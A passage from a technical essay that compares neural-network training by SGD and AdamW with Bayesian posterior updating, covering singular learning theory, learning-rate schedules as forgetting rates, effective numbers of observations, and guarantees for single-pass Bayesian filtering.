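A better reply appeals to gradient noise. Corlouer and colleagues review studies in which SGD slows down along degenerate directions and gradient noise pulls networks towards simpler subnetworks. Training runs could therefore collect in degenerate regions because they have trouble leaving. The proportion of runs in each region might still not match the posterior, since SGD can get stuck at one point along a flat direction, while the posterior spreads over all of it. Defenders of the theory generally accept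 that SGD and the posterior differ. Some expect the relative posterior probabilities of regions to predict the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree, but they say this has yet to be shown.

Another criticism is that λ doesn't explain why networks predict well, even if SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. Suppose a model fits polynomials of degree four, where the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for the constant term. If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, then f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it. The prior has more parameter settings near x⁴, because a product of five numbers is more likely to be close to zero than close to one. The model therefore favors the more complicated function, even though it meets the theory's assumptions.

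Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, replies that he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with a huge number of parameters can predict well at all. He agrees that it does not explain why neural networks do so on real data. The learning coefficient measures complexity relative to a chosen model, so drawing conclusions about simplicity in the everyday sense requires further facts about neural networks.

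### Finite data and very many parameters

Watanabe's expansion applies to a fixed model as the number of observations, n, grows without limit. In practice, models have an enormous number of parameters. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is short for singular learning theory) accepts Bayesian learning as a description of neural networks but argues that this limit is usually out of reach. In the worst case, the n needed to guarantee that the expansion holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The essay adds that a worst case proves little by itself, and gives two examples where the expansion fails.

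In the first, a network learns to add numbers on a clock face, as in 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A theory for networks with many neurons correctly predicts the network's free energy in experiments. To first order, each neuron's weights look like a random draw from one fixed distribution, so the free energy grows with the number of neurons and no single degenerate point determines it.

The second example is a matrix written as a product of two smaller ones. The learning coefficient depends on how many of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate components) are exactly zero. In real networks most of them are small but not zero, and they decline smoothly, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th largest. A singular value s becomes distinguishable from zero only once n is well above 1/s², in suitable units. With an exponent of 0.5, 1/s² equals i, so each additional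 observation makes about one more component distinguishable. The number of distinguishable components therefore keeps growing with n until the components run out, and until then no fixed λ describes the free energy.

Murfet replies that experiments must decide whether an asymptotic formula is useful at a given n. The free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy network he and colleagues studied, and he regards its value for large language models as an open question. Physicists also use expansions successfully outside the range where anyone has proved them valid. This is a reasonable defence of trying the formula, but solvable examples are evidence too, and the matrix example resembles the weights of real networks more than most toy models do. The measured quantities can still be useful when the formula fails. The essay praises experiments that estimate free energies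 and related quantities, and objects only to explaining their results by singular points.

### Long training and small noise

The stationary distribution describes behavior after unlimited time, but training usually lowers the learning rate, and with it the noise, as it goes on. The result depends on whether time goes to infinity or noise goes to zero first. For example, suppose a sampler has stationary density proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where the temperature T represents the size of the noise and the loss L has a shallow and a deep minimum. If the sampler runs forever at a fixed T, and T then goes to zero, all the probability ends up at the deep minimum. If T goes to zero first, the sampler becomes plain gradient descent and stays in the basin where it started.

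The relevant limit depends on how long it takes to cross the barrier between the minima. This time grows roughly as exp(B/T), where B is the height of the barrier. With B = 1, the exponential is about 22,000 at T = 0.1, 5 × 10⁸ at T = 0.05 and 3 × 10⁴³ at T = 0.01. Halving the noise can therefore prevent a run from ever reaching equilibrium when it otherwise would have.

However, large networks may have few barriers of this kind. Huang and Deng review evidence that curved paths of nearly constant loss connect the solutions found by separate training runs, and a proof that in sufficiently large networks with certain activation functions, all the best solutions form one connected set. This weakens the objection based on barriers, but time remains a problem because a connected valley with very many dimensions can take very long to explore, and the noise that drives the exploration often disappears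 at the bottom.

### Fresh examples at every step

The comparisons by Mingard, Hennick, Lavie and their colleagues all use a fixed dataset, so the training runs have a single posterior to match. In single-pass training, the posterior narrows with every new example, while SGD with a constant learning rate approaches a distribution whose width depends on that rate. Agreement on a fixed dataset therefore doesn't guarantee agreement in single-pass training, where SGD most resembles a filter.

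Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks trained on fresh batches. These networks multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, so they can represent only linear functions, but their training dynamics are nonlinear and can be analysed mathematically. The network learns the components of a target matrix from strongest to weakest, and the loss plateaus between them.

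They compared SGD with a simulated Langevin equation whose noise varies with position and direction in the same way as SGD's gradient noise. Both learned the components in the same order, but in one comparison SGD took 200 units of time to learn them all, while the simulated equation took 30. So even a carefully matched equation can give the wrong speed, which is a problem for predicting where training is after a limited number of examples. Two processes can reach the same distribution at different speeds, so this isn't direct evidence against the posterior as a description of the end of training.

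The final distributions are more telling. If the targets contain no noise, gradient noise vanishes once a component is learned, and the theory predicts that SGD ends at exactly the right strength, as gradient descent without noise would. The experiment confirmed this. With noisy targets, the strength of each component fluctuates in an approximately Gaussian way, with variance

ηLσ² s^(2(L−1)/L)/(2B)

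where L is the number of layers, B the batch size, σ² the noise variance and s the strength of the component. The number of examples seen does not appear in this formula. A posterior variance would shrink roughly as 1/n, so SGD at a constant rate can match it at one moment at most.

Experiments on larger networks give a further reason to doubt that noise makes single-pass training Bayesian. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Vyas and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh batches. Switching from high to low noise partway through led to the same solution as using low noise throughout. If the amount of noise barely affects the result, random exploration can't be leading training to the regions where the posterior is concentrated. The alternative explanation from Mingard and colleagues, that some functions occupy far more of parameter space, could still be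 correct.

Both views predict that a network learns stronger components first, but they differ on timing. In a two-layer linear network without noise, a component of strength s that starts at a small value w₀ is half learned at time ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s). For the Bayesian view, suppose the noise variance is 1 and including a component raises λ by 5. Leaving the component out raises the expected loss by s²/2 per observation, so the posterior gives more weight to including it once ns²/2 exceeds 5 ln n. The table uses w₀ = 0.001.

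| Strength s | Time until gradient descent half learns it | Observations until the posterior includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 215 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 1,120 |

Each time the strength is halved, the training time grows by a factor of about 1.8, but the number of observations that the posterior needs grows by a factor of five or six. In a single pass with a constant learning rate and batch size, training time is proportional to the number of examples, so the spacing of the drops in the loss could distinguish the two accounts. However, the large-data formula is rough at 36 observations, and a fair test would need the same noise for both accounts.

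## How many past observations the weights reflect

The large-data formulas for the full posterior depend on n, the number of observations, and weight every observation equally. Most training runs give recent examples much more weight than early ones, so after 100,000 examples the parameters may reflect only a few thousand examples' worth of evidence. For the online natural gradient, the learning rate determines exactly how much weight each example gets.

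### Learning rates as forgetting rates

The equivalence between the online natural gradient and the extended Kalman filter needs a learning rate of 1/(t + 1). Ollivier also proved a version for other rates, Proposition 3, in which the filter has fading memory. Before each new observation, the filter multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier ones by 1 − fₜ, where fₜ is the forgetting rate. The two algorithms are identical if the natural gradient uses the same rate ηₜ for the parameters and for its Fisher average, and

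1 − fₜ = ηₜ₋₁/ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁

Let Sₜ be the total weight of the evidence, counting the newest observation as 1. Forgetting shrinks the old total and the new observation adds 1, so Sₜ = (1 − fₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + 1. The learning rate is the newest observation's share of the total, ηₜ = 1/Sₜ. Substituting Sₜ = 1/ηₜ into the first equation gives the formula. A learning rate of 1/(t + 1) gives fₜ = 0, and a constant learning rate η gives a forgetting rate of η.

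A quadratic problem shows what this does to the data. Suppose the loss on observation t is ½(θ − yₜ)ᵀJ(θ − yₜ), where yₜ is a noisy measurement of the best parameters with covariance J⁻¹. The natural gradient cancels J, and the step becomes

θₜ = (1 − ηₜ)θₜ₋₁ + ηₜyₜ

After n steps, the estimate is a weighted average of the starting value and the observations. Observation i has the weight

wᵢ = ηᵢ(1 − ηᵢ₊₁)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂) ⋯ (1 − ηₙ)

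If the weights wᵢ are scaled to add up to one, the effective number of observations is N = 1/Σwᵢ². The estimate is as precise as an equally weighted average of N observations.

With n = 100,000 and a rate of 1/(t + 1), all the weights are equal and N is 100,000. With a constant rate η, each step into the past multiplies the weight by 1 − η. The squared weights then sum to η/(2 − η), and N is the reciprocal of that sum. For η = 0.001, N is 1,999, and a longer run would not raise it.

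Now let the rate fall linearly from 0.001 to zero. At u steps before the end, it is au, where a = 0.001/100,000 = 10⁻⁸. The weight of the observation at that point is approximately

w(u) = au exp(−au²/2)

This is largest at u = 1/√a = 10,000. Integrating the square gives N = 4/√(πa), or about 22,600. The table also includes a linear decay that stops at a tenth of the starting rate.

| Learning rate | Effective number | Variance relative to equal weights | Weight left on the starting value |
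|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 100,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Constant, 0.001 | 2,000 | 50 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Linear, 0.001 to 0.0001 | 14,800 | 6.7 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Linear, 0.001 to 0 | 22,600 | 4.4 | 10⁻²² |

In the last row, observations made 5,000 to 20,000 steps before the end have about three quarters of the weight. The final 1,000 observations have half a per cent, and the first 50,000 together have about four millionths.

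*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weight formula to explain why decaying the learning rate to zero works well in language models. A high rate early on moves the weights away from their random start, and a falling rate later reduces noise by averaging over more updates. A model with 610 million parameters, trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero, reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate decayed to a tenth of its peak.

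When the learning rate decays to zero, however, Proposition 3 gives fₜ ≈ au − 1/u, which is negative for the last 10,000 steps. At 100 steps before the end, the equivalent filter multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by about 1.01 instead of reducing it. By the last step with a nonzero rate, the filter's precision is that of 100 million observations, a thousand times as many as the data contained. Its covariance is therefore meaningless, although the average is still a good estimate.

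### Keeping the prior while forgetting the data

Fading memory also erases the prior. At a constant rate of 0.001, the prior starts with the weight of 1,000 observations and has the weight of 0.045 observations after 10,000 steps. Ollivier points out that with a rate of 1/√t, the filter works with roughly the last √t observations, and the prior's weight falls about as fast as exp(−√t). The prior therefore disappears when the filter relies on little data, which is when a prior would be most useful.

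Proposition 4 restores it. Suppose the prior has mean θ₀ and covariance Σ₀ and should permanently have the weight of c observations. The update becomes

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ(Jₜ + ηₜcΣ₀⁻¹)⁻¹[∇ℓₜ + fₜcΣ₀⁻¹(θₜ₋₁ − θ₀)]

The first change, which engineers call Tikhonov regularisation, adds part of the prior precision to the Fisher matrix and makes the matrix easier to invert. The second change is weight decay towards the prior mean. At the previous estimate, the slopes of the old data and of the prior cancelled out. Forgetting a fraction fₜ of the data leaves the same fraction of the prior's slope unbalanced, and the weight decay term is this unbalanced part. Without forgetting, the weight decay disappears because the original prior keeps its influence.

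The learning rates, the prior and c therefore determine the strength of both terms. Ollivier suggests c = 1 as a possible value but does not test it.

### A separate memory for each direction in plain SGD

Plain SGD replaces the filter's covariance with the learning rate η times the identity matrix. If each observation adds h to the precision in some direction, the filter must discard h before every observation to keep the variance in that direction at η. This is a fraction ηh of the total precision 1/η, so the forgetting rate in that direction is ηh.

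The step itself gives the same answer. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, write SGD on a quadratic loss as

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₜ + ηh yₜ

where yₜ is the value that would minimise the loss on the current batch. SGD therefore forgets over about 1/(ηh) steps. The table uses η = 0.01 and 100,000 steps.

| Curvature h | Forgetting time in steps | Effective number | Weight left on the starting value |
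|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 92,400 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 99% |

In this run, the effective number of past observations varies by direction. In the steepest direction, the weights reflect a few recent examples. In the flattest, they reflect all the examples almost equally, but the starting value accounts for 99 per cent of their value. The effective number can therefore be high even when the examples have had little effect on the weights.

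Learning-rate decay reduces these differences but does not remove them. If the rate falls linearly from 0.01 to zero, the effective numbers in the first two rows become about 2,260 and 22,600, a factor of 10 apart instead of about 100. The third direction still keeps 61 per cent of its weight on the starting value. The full natural gradient would remove the differences.

### Weight decay as an averaging time

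Language-model developers mostly use AdamW. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, noticed that its weight decay makes the weights a moving average too. Write ω for the weight-decay coefficient and gₜ for Adam's gradient after it has divided by the root-mean-square. Then

θₜ = (1 − ηω)θₜ₋₁ − ηgₜ = (1 − ηω)θₜ₋₁ + ηω(−gₜ/ω)

The second form is an average of the scaled updates −gₜ/ω over roughly the last 1/(ηω) steps. With η = 0.0003 and ω = 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps. Wang and Aitchison also proved that if multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged, these settings affect the path of training only through the averaging time (including how it changes during the run) and the size of the first step relative to the initial weights.

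They then looked for the best averaging time on datasets of different sizes. They trained image classifiers for 100 epochs on between 80 and about 1,280 ImageNet pictures per class. The best weight decay fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best averaging time, measured in epochs, changed much less. They found the same pattern in a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for about four epochs on a quarter, half or all of a web-text collection. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) also reports a roughly constant best averaging time for fine-tuning a small text-retrieval model.

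In single-pass training, the best averaging time is a shrinking share of the run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The best averaging time at the peak learning rate, as a share of the run, closely followed

1.084 × (tokens per parameter)^(−0.527)

In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) found the same square-root scaling in a model with 51 million parameters. Wang and Aitchison could easily have missed this scaling in their language-model experiment, because it changes the best averaging time in epochs by a factor of about two over a fourfold range of data, and they tried weight-decay values spaced by factors of two.

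Estimating the memory from the peak learning rate gives too low a figure, because Bergsma and colleagues lowered the rate to zero. Applying the earlier weight formula to their schedule, including its warm-up, gives the last column of this table for the 111-million-parameter model.

| Tokens per parameter | Total tokens | Averaging time at peak rate | Effective share of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
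| 20 | 2.2 billion | 22% of the run | 84% |
| 200 | 22 billion | 6.6% | 55% |
| 1,280 | 140 billion | 2.5% | 34% |

From the first row to the last, the data grow 64-fold, the averaging time at the peak rate, measured in tokens, grows about 7-fold, and the effective number grows about 26-fold. By this measure, well-tuned language-model training comes much closer to weighting all observations equally than training at a constant learning rate would.

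However, these are weights on updates, not on observations. Each update depends on the weights at the time, which depend on earlier updates. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and treat the average as a conceptual model that makes useful predictions. A quadratic loss shows how much it can matter. Suppose dividing by the root-mean-square gradient turns the curvature h into k. Without momentum, one step of AdamW is

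θₜ = (1 − ηω − ηk)θₜ₋₁ + ηk yₜ

The evidence from an old observation fades at the rate ηω + ηk. With ω = 0.1, k = 1 and η = 0.0003, the memory lasts 1/(1.1η), or about 3,000 steps, compared with 33,000 from weight decay alone. The averaging time is therefore an upper limit on the memory for observations. It is accurate only in directions where k is much smaller than ω. In those directions, weight decay pulls the estimate most of the way to zero.

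Weight decay also has nearly opposite functions in the two accounts. In Ollivier's Proposition 4, the learning rate causes the forgetting and weight decay keeps the prior from being forgotten, whereas in AdamW, weight decay makes old updates fade. Proposition 3 also requires old curvature and old parameter updates to be forgotten at the same rate, which AdamW does not do. In one of the 20-token runs, with 5,568 steps, the average of squared gradients covers about 20 steps, while the averaging time for parameter updates at the peak learning rate is about 1,250 steps.

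Some runs are too short for weight decay to matter much. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) gives an example with a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁶ and ω = 0.1, where the decay time of the weights' overall size is 327,680 steps, at least as long as a typical run. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps. The averaging view would predict this result for such short runs, and the result is little evidence about longer ones.

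### Measuring what the final weights retain

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness measured the memory of trained networks more directly. They used the final weights to compute the loss on every training batch, in the original order. Across about 600 such curves, from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the loss was lowest for batches from a particular part of the run. If the network had retained all batches equally, the loss would have been the same throughout, apart from random variation. When the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, the lowest loss came shortly before the end of the run, and the loss rose again for the last batches. This agrees with the quadratic example, where the final observations have almost no weight.

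The researchers also trained a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, with 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text placed in a different tenth of the run each time. Placing the text where the curve was lowest gave the best loss on held-out text of the same kind. The same reasoning may explain why Meta's largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from a final phase of mathematics problems that helped a smaller one. The largest model's batches held 16 million tokens, so the last 40 million tokens covered only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

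The averaging weights alone did not predict these curves. If c is an update's weight and s is the fraction of training completed when it occurred, the formula that worked, up to scaling, was

loss on the batch = 1 − c^0.5 × s^m

The factor s^m, where m is fitted, reduces the influence of early batches beyond what the averaging weights imply. With m predicted from the smallest models, the correlation with the measured shape was about 0.98, even for much larger models.

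The researchers attribute the extra factor to drift. An early gradient points towards the best parameters for its batch, as estimated from the weights at the time. Once the weights have moved far away, the gradient for the same batch may point in a different direction. A comparison of two 3.9-billion-parameter runs supports this explanation. Both used the same data, learning rates and averaging weights, but one started from random weights and the other from a trained network. In the run that started from a trained network, the weights had less far to move, and the curve followed the averaging weights closely. In the run that started from random weights, the final weights reflected early batches much less.

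Lower loss on an old batch doesn't fully measure that batch's influence. Early data may determine which solution the network approaches, and so affect the outcome long after the network has forgotten the individual examples. Neither a retention curve nor an effective number of observations captures this influence, which is central to the view that the path of training determines the result.

### When forgetting improves the estimate

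Forgetting is useful when the early estimates were poor, because it gradually removes outdated curvature that the extended Kalman filter would otherwise keep. Ollivier notes that a rate of 1/(t + 1) is far from optimal when training starts far from the solution, and that fading memory often helps when the data don't follow the model.

For example, suppose a model predicts θ², the prior is N(10, 100), the noise variance is 1, and ten observations all equal 4. The correct value of θ nearest the prior mean is 2. This table compares the ordinary filter with one that halves its old precision before each observation.

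| After ten observations | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 3.61 | 0.03 |
| Half forgotten each time | 2.12 | 0.15 |

At θ = 10, the model's slope is 20, so the first observation adds 400 to the precision. At θ = 2, it would add only 16. The ordinary filter keeps the 400 and moves more and more slowly, ending about 50 of its own standard deviations from the answer, whereas the forgetful filter ends within one of its own.

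This justifies forgetting early in training, but not a constant forgetting rate throughout. Once the approximations are good, discarding evidence only adds noise. The best schedule would forget quickly at first and slowly later, and recent results on language models are consistent with this. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed memory suits language data poorly, because after t steps the useful signal is spread over a period proportional to t. They let the memory for gradients grow with t and made weight decay fall as 1/t. In models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the resulting optimiser was up to 40 per cent more compute-efficient than tuned AdamW. For some other optimisers, the change to weight decay alone improved performance by about 10 per cent.

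Everett and Qiu found a similar preference for longer memory when they kept its length fixed within each run. The best memory length for AdamW's squared gradients rose from 20 steps to 1,280 as the run became 128 times longer. They warn that very long memories may become unstable, especially early in training when the gradients change quickly.

These findings support fading memory as a repair for an approximate filter. They give no reason to discount old observations in the full posterior, because exact Bayesian updating never linearises the model and so has no bad approximations to remove.

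### Replacing n with an effective number

A supporter of equilibrium asymptotics could accept all this and replace n with N. In the quadratic problem under natural gradient, this correctly predicts the estimate's expected excess loss, which is the learning coefficient λ divided by N. With 1,000 parameters, λ is 500. A constant learning rate of 0.001 makes N about 2,000, so the excess loss settles at about 0.25. Because it stays there, the running total of the excess grows in proportion to n instead of ln n.

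If the learning rate falls as c/t with c at least 1, the effective number of observations, N, is n(2c − 1)/c², which grows in proportion to n. For c = 2, N is three quarters of n, so λ ln N differs from λ ln n only by a constant. Equilibrium asymptotics could then give the right growth rate even though the observations have unequal weights.

N describes how much the estimate varies across repeated datasets, while the width of a posterior depends on the total weight of its evidence, S = 1/η. With equal weights and no prior, N and S both equal n, the number of observations. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, N is about 2,000 and S is 1,000, a small difference on a logarithmic scale. When the rate decays linearly to zero, N is 22,600 but S grows without limit.

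The large-data theory doesn't determine whether to use N or S, and the choice between them can reverse a prediction. In the earlier two-region example, the posterior favors the simple region A up to about 43,000 observations and the accurate region B after that. With 100,000 equally weighted observations, it favors B. At a constant rate of 0.001, the prediction is A with either number, however long the run. Under linear decay, the prediction is still A with N, but it is B with S, which passes 43,000 about 2,300 steps before the end.

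Plain SGD causes a more serious problem because N differs between directions. For the first three directions in the earlier SGD table, the geometric mean of the effective numbers is about 1,500. In a regular model, putting this mean into (d/2) ln n gives the same total as summing ½ ln N over the directions. But the mean is about 80 times too large for the steepest direction and 60 times too small for the flattest of the three. It also leaves out the 37 per cent of the weight that remains on the starting value in the flattest direction.

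In a singular model, even the list of directions isn't fixed. In the earlier example with a divergence of a²b², every b is optimal along the line a = 0, and the curvature in the direction of a is 2b². With η = 0.01, SGD forgets in that direction over 50 steps at b = 1 and over 500,000 steps at b = 0.01. The value λ = 1/2 comes from an integral over all these points with the same n at each, so an effective number of observations that differs by a factor of 10,000 between those two values of b can't simply replace n.

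## Whether approximation errors build up in a single pass

A filter can give every observation full weight and still end up far from the full posterior, because each approximate posterior carries its error into the next step and a single pass never revisits old data to correct it. These errors persist, but in favourable models they grow much more slowly than the evidence.

### How an error carries forward

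According to *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025), almost every approximation breaks the recursion in Bayes' rule, even in conjugate models if the approximation drops correlations.

Suppose that at step s the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly to its current belief and then replaces the result with a Gaussian. Let eₛ(θ) be the log density of the exact result minus that of the Gaussian. Up to a constant,

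log full posterior after t steps = log exact update at step t + e₁(θ) + … + eₜ₋₁(θ)

The learner has discarded the terms e₁ to eₜ₋₁. The final belief is close to the full posterior if the slopes of these terms near the peak cancel or stay small, but it has the wrong centre if the slopes add up.

A rough calculation with one parameter shows how fast they add up. Suppose that each observation adds about 1 to the precision and that the filter replaces each loss with a quadratic at its current estimate. If the third derivative of the loss is k, the slope of that quadratic is wrong by kr²/2 at a distance r from the estimate. After s observations the estimate is typically about 1/√s from its final value, so the slope error is about k/(2s). Over n observations these errors sum to (k/2) ln n. Dividing by the total precision n gives the shift in the estimate, and the posterior standard deviation is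 1/√n, so

shift in standard deviations ≈ (k/2) ln n/√n

For k = 1, this is 0.046 after 10,000 observations and 0.007 after a million. But if the first 100 estimates were all 3 units away, they alone would contribute a slope error of 450. The final estimate would then be off by 4.5 standard deviations after 10,000 observations and by 0.45 after a million.

### A guarantee for large batches

Lee, Choi and Chae (2025) proved in *Online Bernstein–von Mises theorem* that the accumulated error can be negligible if the batches are large enough. They divide n independent observations into T batches of size b and start from a Gaussian prior with a full covariance matrix. For each batch, the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, then picks the Gaussian q with the smallest KL(q‖exact update) and uses it as the prior for the next batch.

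The theorem measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. It ranges from 0 to 1. Shifting a Gaussian by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a distance of 0.04, and shifting it by a full standard deviation gives 0.38.

With probability at least 1 − 3/b, the distance between the sequential posterior and the full posterior after every batch is at most

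C √(D³/b)

where D is the largest of the number of parameters d, log b and log T, and C depends on the model. If d is fixed, the batch size must be well above (log n)⁴. If d grows as a power of n, a batch size well above d³ is sufficient, provided that C stays bounded. The distance then goes to zero, so the sequential posterior has the same Gaussian limit as the full posterior in the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Its 95 per cent regions also contain the true parameter about 95 per cent of the time.

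For a million observations, (log n)⁴ is about 36,000, and for a billion it is about 184,000, which would allow about 5,400 batches. These figures illustrate only how slowly the requirement grows, because "well above" refers to a ratio that increases without limit. The other condition is far more demanding, since with 1,000 parameters d³ is already a billion observations per batch.

The d³ factor may be avoidable. Lee and colleagues obtain d² instead when the learner uses a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak that matches the curvature there. They attribute the extra factor of d to their proof rather than to the variational method.

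In the Laplace version, the bound on the error from a single step is proportional to t^(−3/2) √(d²/b), so it is a thousand times smaller at the hundredth batch than at the first. But the bound on the accumulated error depends on b and does not fall with t, so a longer stream of small batches gets no better guarantee. At b = 1 this bound will usually exceed 1, which makes it uninformative because total variation distance is never larger than 1.

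### The conjecture about single observations

Lee and colleagues conjecture that their result fails with one observation per step (b = 1). Their proof needs the log-likelihood of each batch to be nearly quadratic, which requires many more observations in the batch than there are parameters. In their simulations with b = 1, the relative efficiency was well above 1, so the sequential estimate was clearly less accurate than an estimate from all the data at once. A relative efficiency of 2 would mean that the sequential estimate was only as accurate as an estimate from half the data at once.

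By contrast, Opper and Winther concluded in *A Bayesian approach to on-line learning* (1999) that projecting onto a Gaussian after every example achieves asymptotic efficiency, the best possible accuracy in the long run. Their projection keeps the mean and covariance of the exact update, as *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?* (2015) describes, so it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from Lee and colleagues' method. The two results concern different algorithms, so both could be right.

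Simulations of finite length also can't distinguish a permanent loss of efficiency from the slowly fading effect of bad early steps. In the rough calculation above, early errors still mattered after a million observations but vanished in the limit. The simulations are therefore good evidence of a loss at practical sample sizes, but weaker evidence for the conjecture.

### A closed-form update and a warm start

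Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime*, proved a version of the theorem for single observations by changing the algorithm. They replace the newest loss with its quadratic approximation at the current mean m, which gives the update

Pₜ⁻¹ = Pₜ₋₁⁻¹ + ∇²ℓₜ(mₜ₋₁)

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ − Pₜ ∇ℓₜ(mₜ₋₁)

The exact variational step in the 2025 experiments needed an iterative search with random draws at every update. This step works without the search or the random draws, and it has no learning rate to tune.

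In logistic regression, the curvature ∇²ℓ equals the Fisher information matrix for that input. The update is therefore exactly the extended Kalman filter, which is also Ollivier's online natural gradient. The theorem gives conditions under which this algorithm follows the posterior. Several earlier analyses of similar methods used the old covariance Pₜ₋₁ in the second line because that makes the proof easier. Lee and colleagues use the updated covariance Pₜ there, as the filter does.

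A quadratic approximation can be badly wrong far from the minimum. They illustrate this with Newton's method on f(x) = √(x² + 1), which has its minimum at 0. The slope is x/√(x² + 1) and the curvature is (x² + 1)^(−3/2), so the step leads to

x − x(x² + 1) = −x³

This converges to 0 if |x| is below 1 and diverges if |x| is above 1. If x is exactly 1, it alternates between 1 and −1.

| Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
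|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.729 | 0.387 | −0.058 | 0.0002 |
| 1.1 | −1.331 | 2.358 | −13.1 | 2,253 |

A filter is less prone to overshooting than Newton's method because it divides the gradient by the accumulated precision, not just the newest curvature. Suppose this function is the loss on every observation and the mean starts at 10. With a prior variance of 1, the filter's first step moves the mean to 9.0, while Newton's method would jump to −1,000. With a prior variance of 100, the filter is only weakly protected, and its first three steps take the mean to −80.6, 10.4 and −73.5.

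The other change to the algorithm is a warm start. For the first t₀ observations, the learner refits the model to all the data so far and finds the peak of the posterior. After that it makes one update per observation and never looks back. The theorem requires

t₀ ≥ M(d ln d + x)

where M is a sufficiently large constant, the chance of failure is a small multiple of e^(−x), and ln 3 replaces ln d when d is below 3. It also assumes that the estimates from refitting lie close to the true parameter. The method is therefore not strictly single-pass during the warm start.

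Under these and some regularity conditions, the estimate stays within a constant times √((d ln t + x)/t) of the true parameter. Once t is some multiple of t₀, the total variation distance from the full posterior is at most of order

ln(t/t₀)(d ln t + x)/√t

plus the error of the classical Gaussian approximation. For fixed d, this goes to zero as the stream grows, even though each step uses a single observation.

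The proof follows V, the squared distance between the estimate and the true parameter, in units set by the belief's own precision. From one step to the next,

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ Vₜ + εₜVₜ^(3/2) + uₜ₊₁

where εₜ is small and the terms u add up slowly. The middle term explains the need for a good start. If V rises from 1 to 100, V^(3/2) rises from 1 to 1,000, so a large error can feed its own growth. If V starts small enough, it grows only logarithmically.

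### Trials with and without the warm start

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated logistic and Poisson regression (a model for counts), using 10,000 observations and repeating each experiment 500 times. They set M = 1 and x = 5, which gives warm starts of 7, 29 and 201 observations for models with 1, 10 and 50 parameters.

The next table shows how often a 95 per cent interval contained the true coefficient in the experiments with 10 parameters. Each entry gives the lowest and highest percentage of runs across the 10 coefficients. The inputs were either independent or strongly correlated. Maximum likelihood used all the data at once, and the estimate from averaged SGD is the running average of the SGD iterates.

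| Method | Logistic, independent | Logistic, correlated | Poisson, independent | Poisson, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 94–96 | 94–97 | 92–96 | 94–97 |
| One pass after warm start | 94–97 | 94–97 | 92–96 | 94–97 |
| One pass, no warm start | 94–97 | 94–97 | 80–84 | 87–89 |
| Averaged SGD | 84–93 | 0–100 | 84–94 | 0–99 |

In logistic regression, the warm start made almost no difference to coverage. In Poisson regression without it, too many intervals missed the true value. These intervals were only about 2 per cent shorter than the maximum likelihood intervals, so the main error was in their centres. With independent inputs, average coverage was 83 per cent. Gaussian errors with about twice the stated variance would produce this figure, and would correspond to an effective sample size of about 5,000 out of 10,000 observations. A minority of badly wrong runs could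 also produce it.

The difference between the models probably comes from their curvature. In logistic regression, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25, so no single observation can add much false precision. In Poisson regression, it is proportional to the predicted count, which is exponential in the parameters. The experiments began at a distance of √5 from the true parameters with inputs of length 1, so the first predicted count could be wrong by a factor of up to 9.4, and the filter permanently keeps the curvature computed from that count.

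A short warm start was enough to keep approximation errors from building up. The Poisson estimates were as accurate as maximum likelihood once M was above about 0.25, or 8 observations for 10 parameters. When Lee and colleagues moved the starting point further away, the estimates stayed accurate with a warm start of 29 observations but got substantially worse without one.

### Efficiency without a posterior

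Some forms of SGD are provably efficient in a single pass without storing a belief. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992 independently proposed averaging the SGD iterates, and Polyak and Juditsky proved that the average has a Gaussian limit. In 2017, Toulis and Airoldi proved that implicit SGD is asymptotically efficient. This variant evaluates the gradient at the new parameters instead of the old ones, which makes it more stable.

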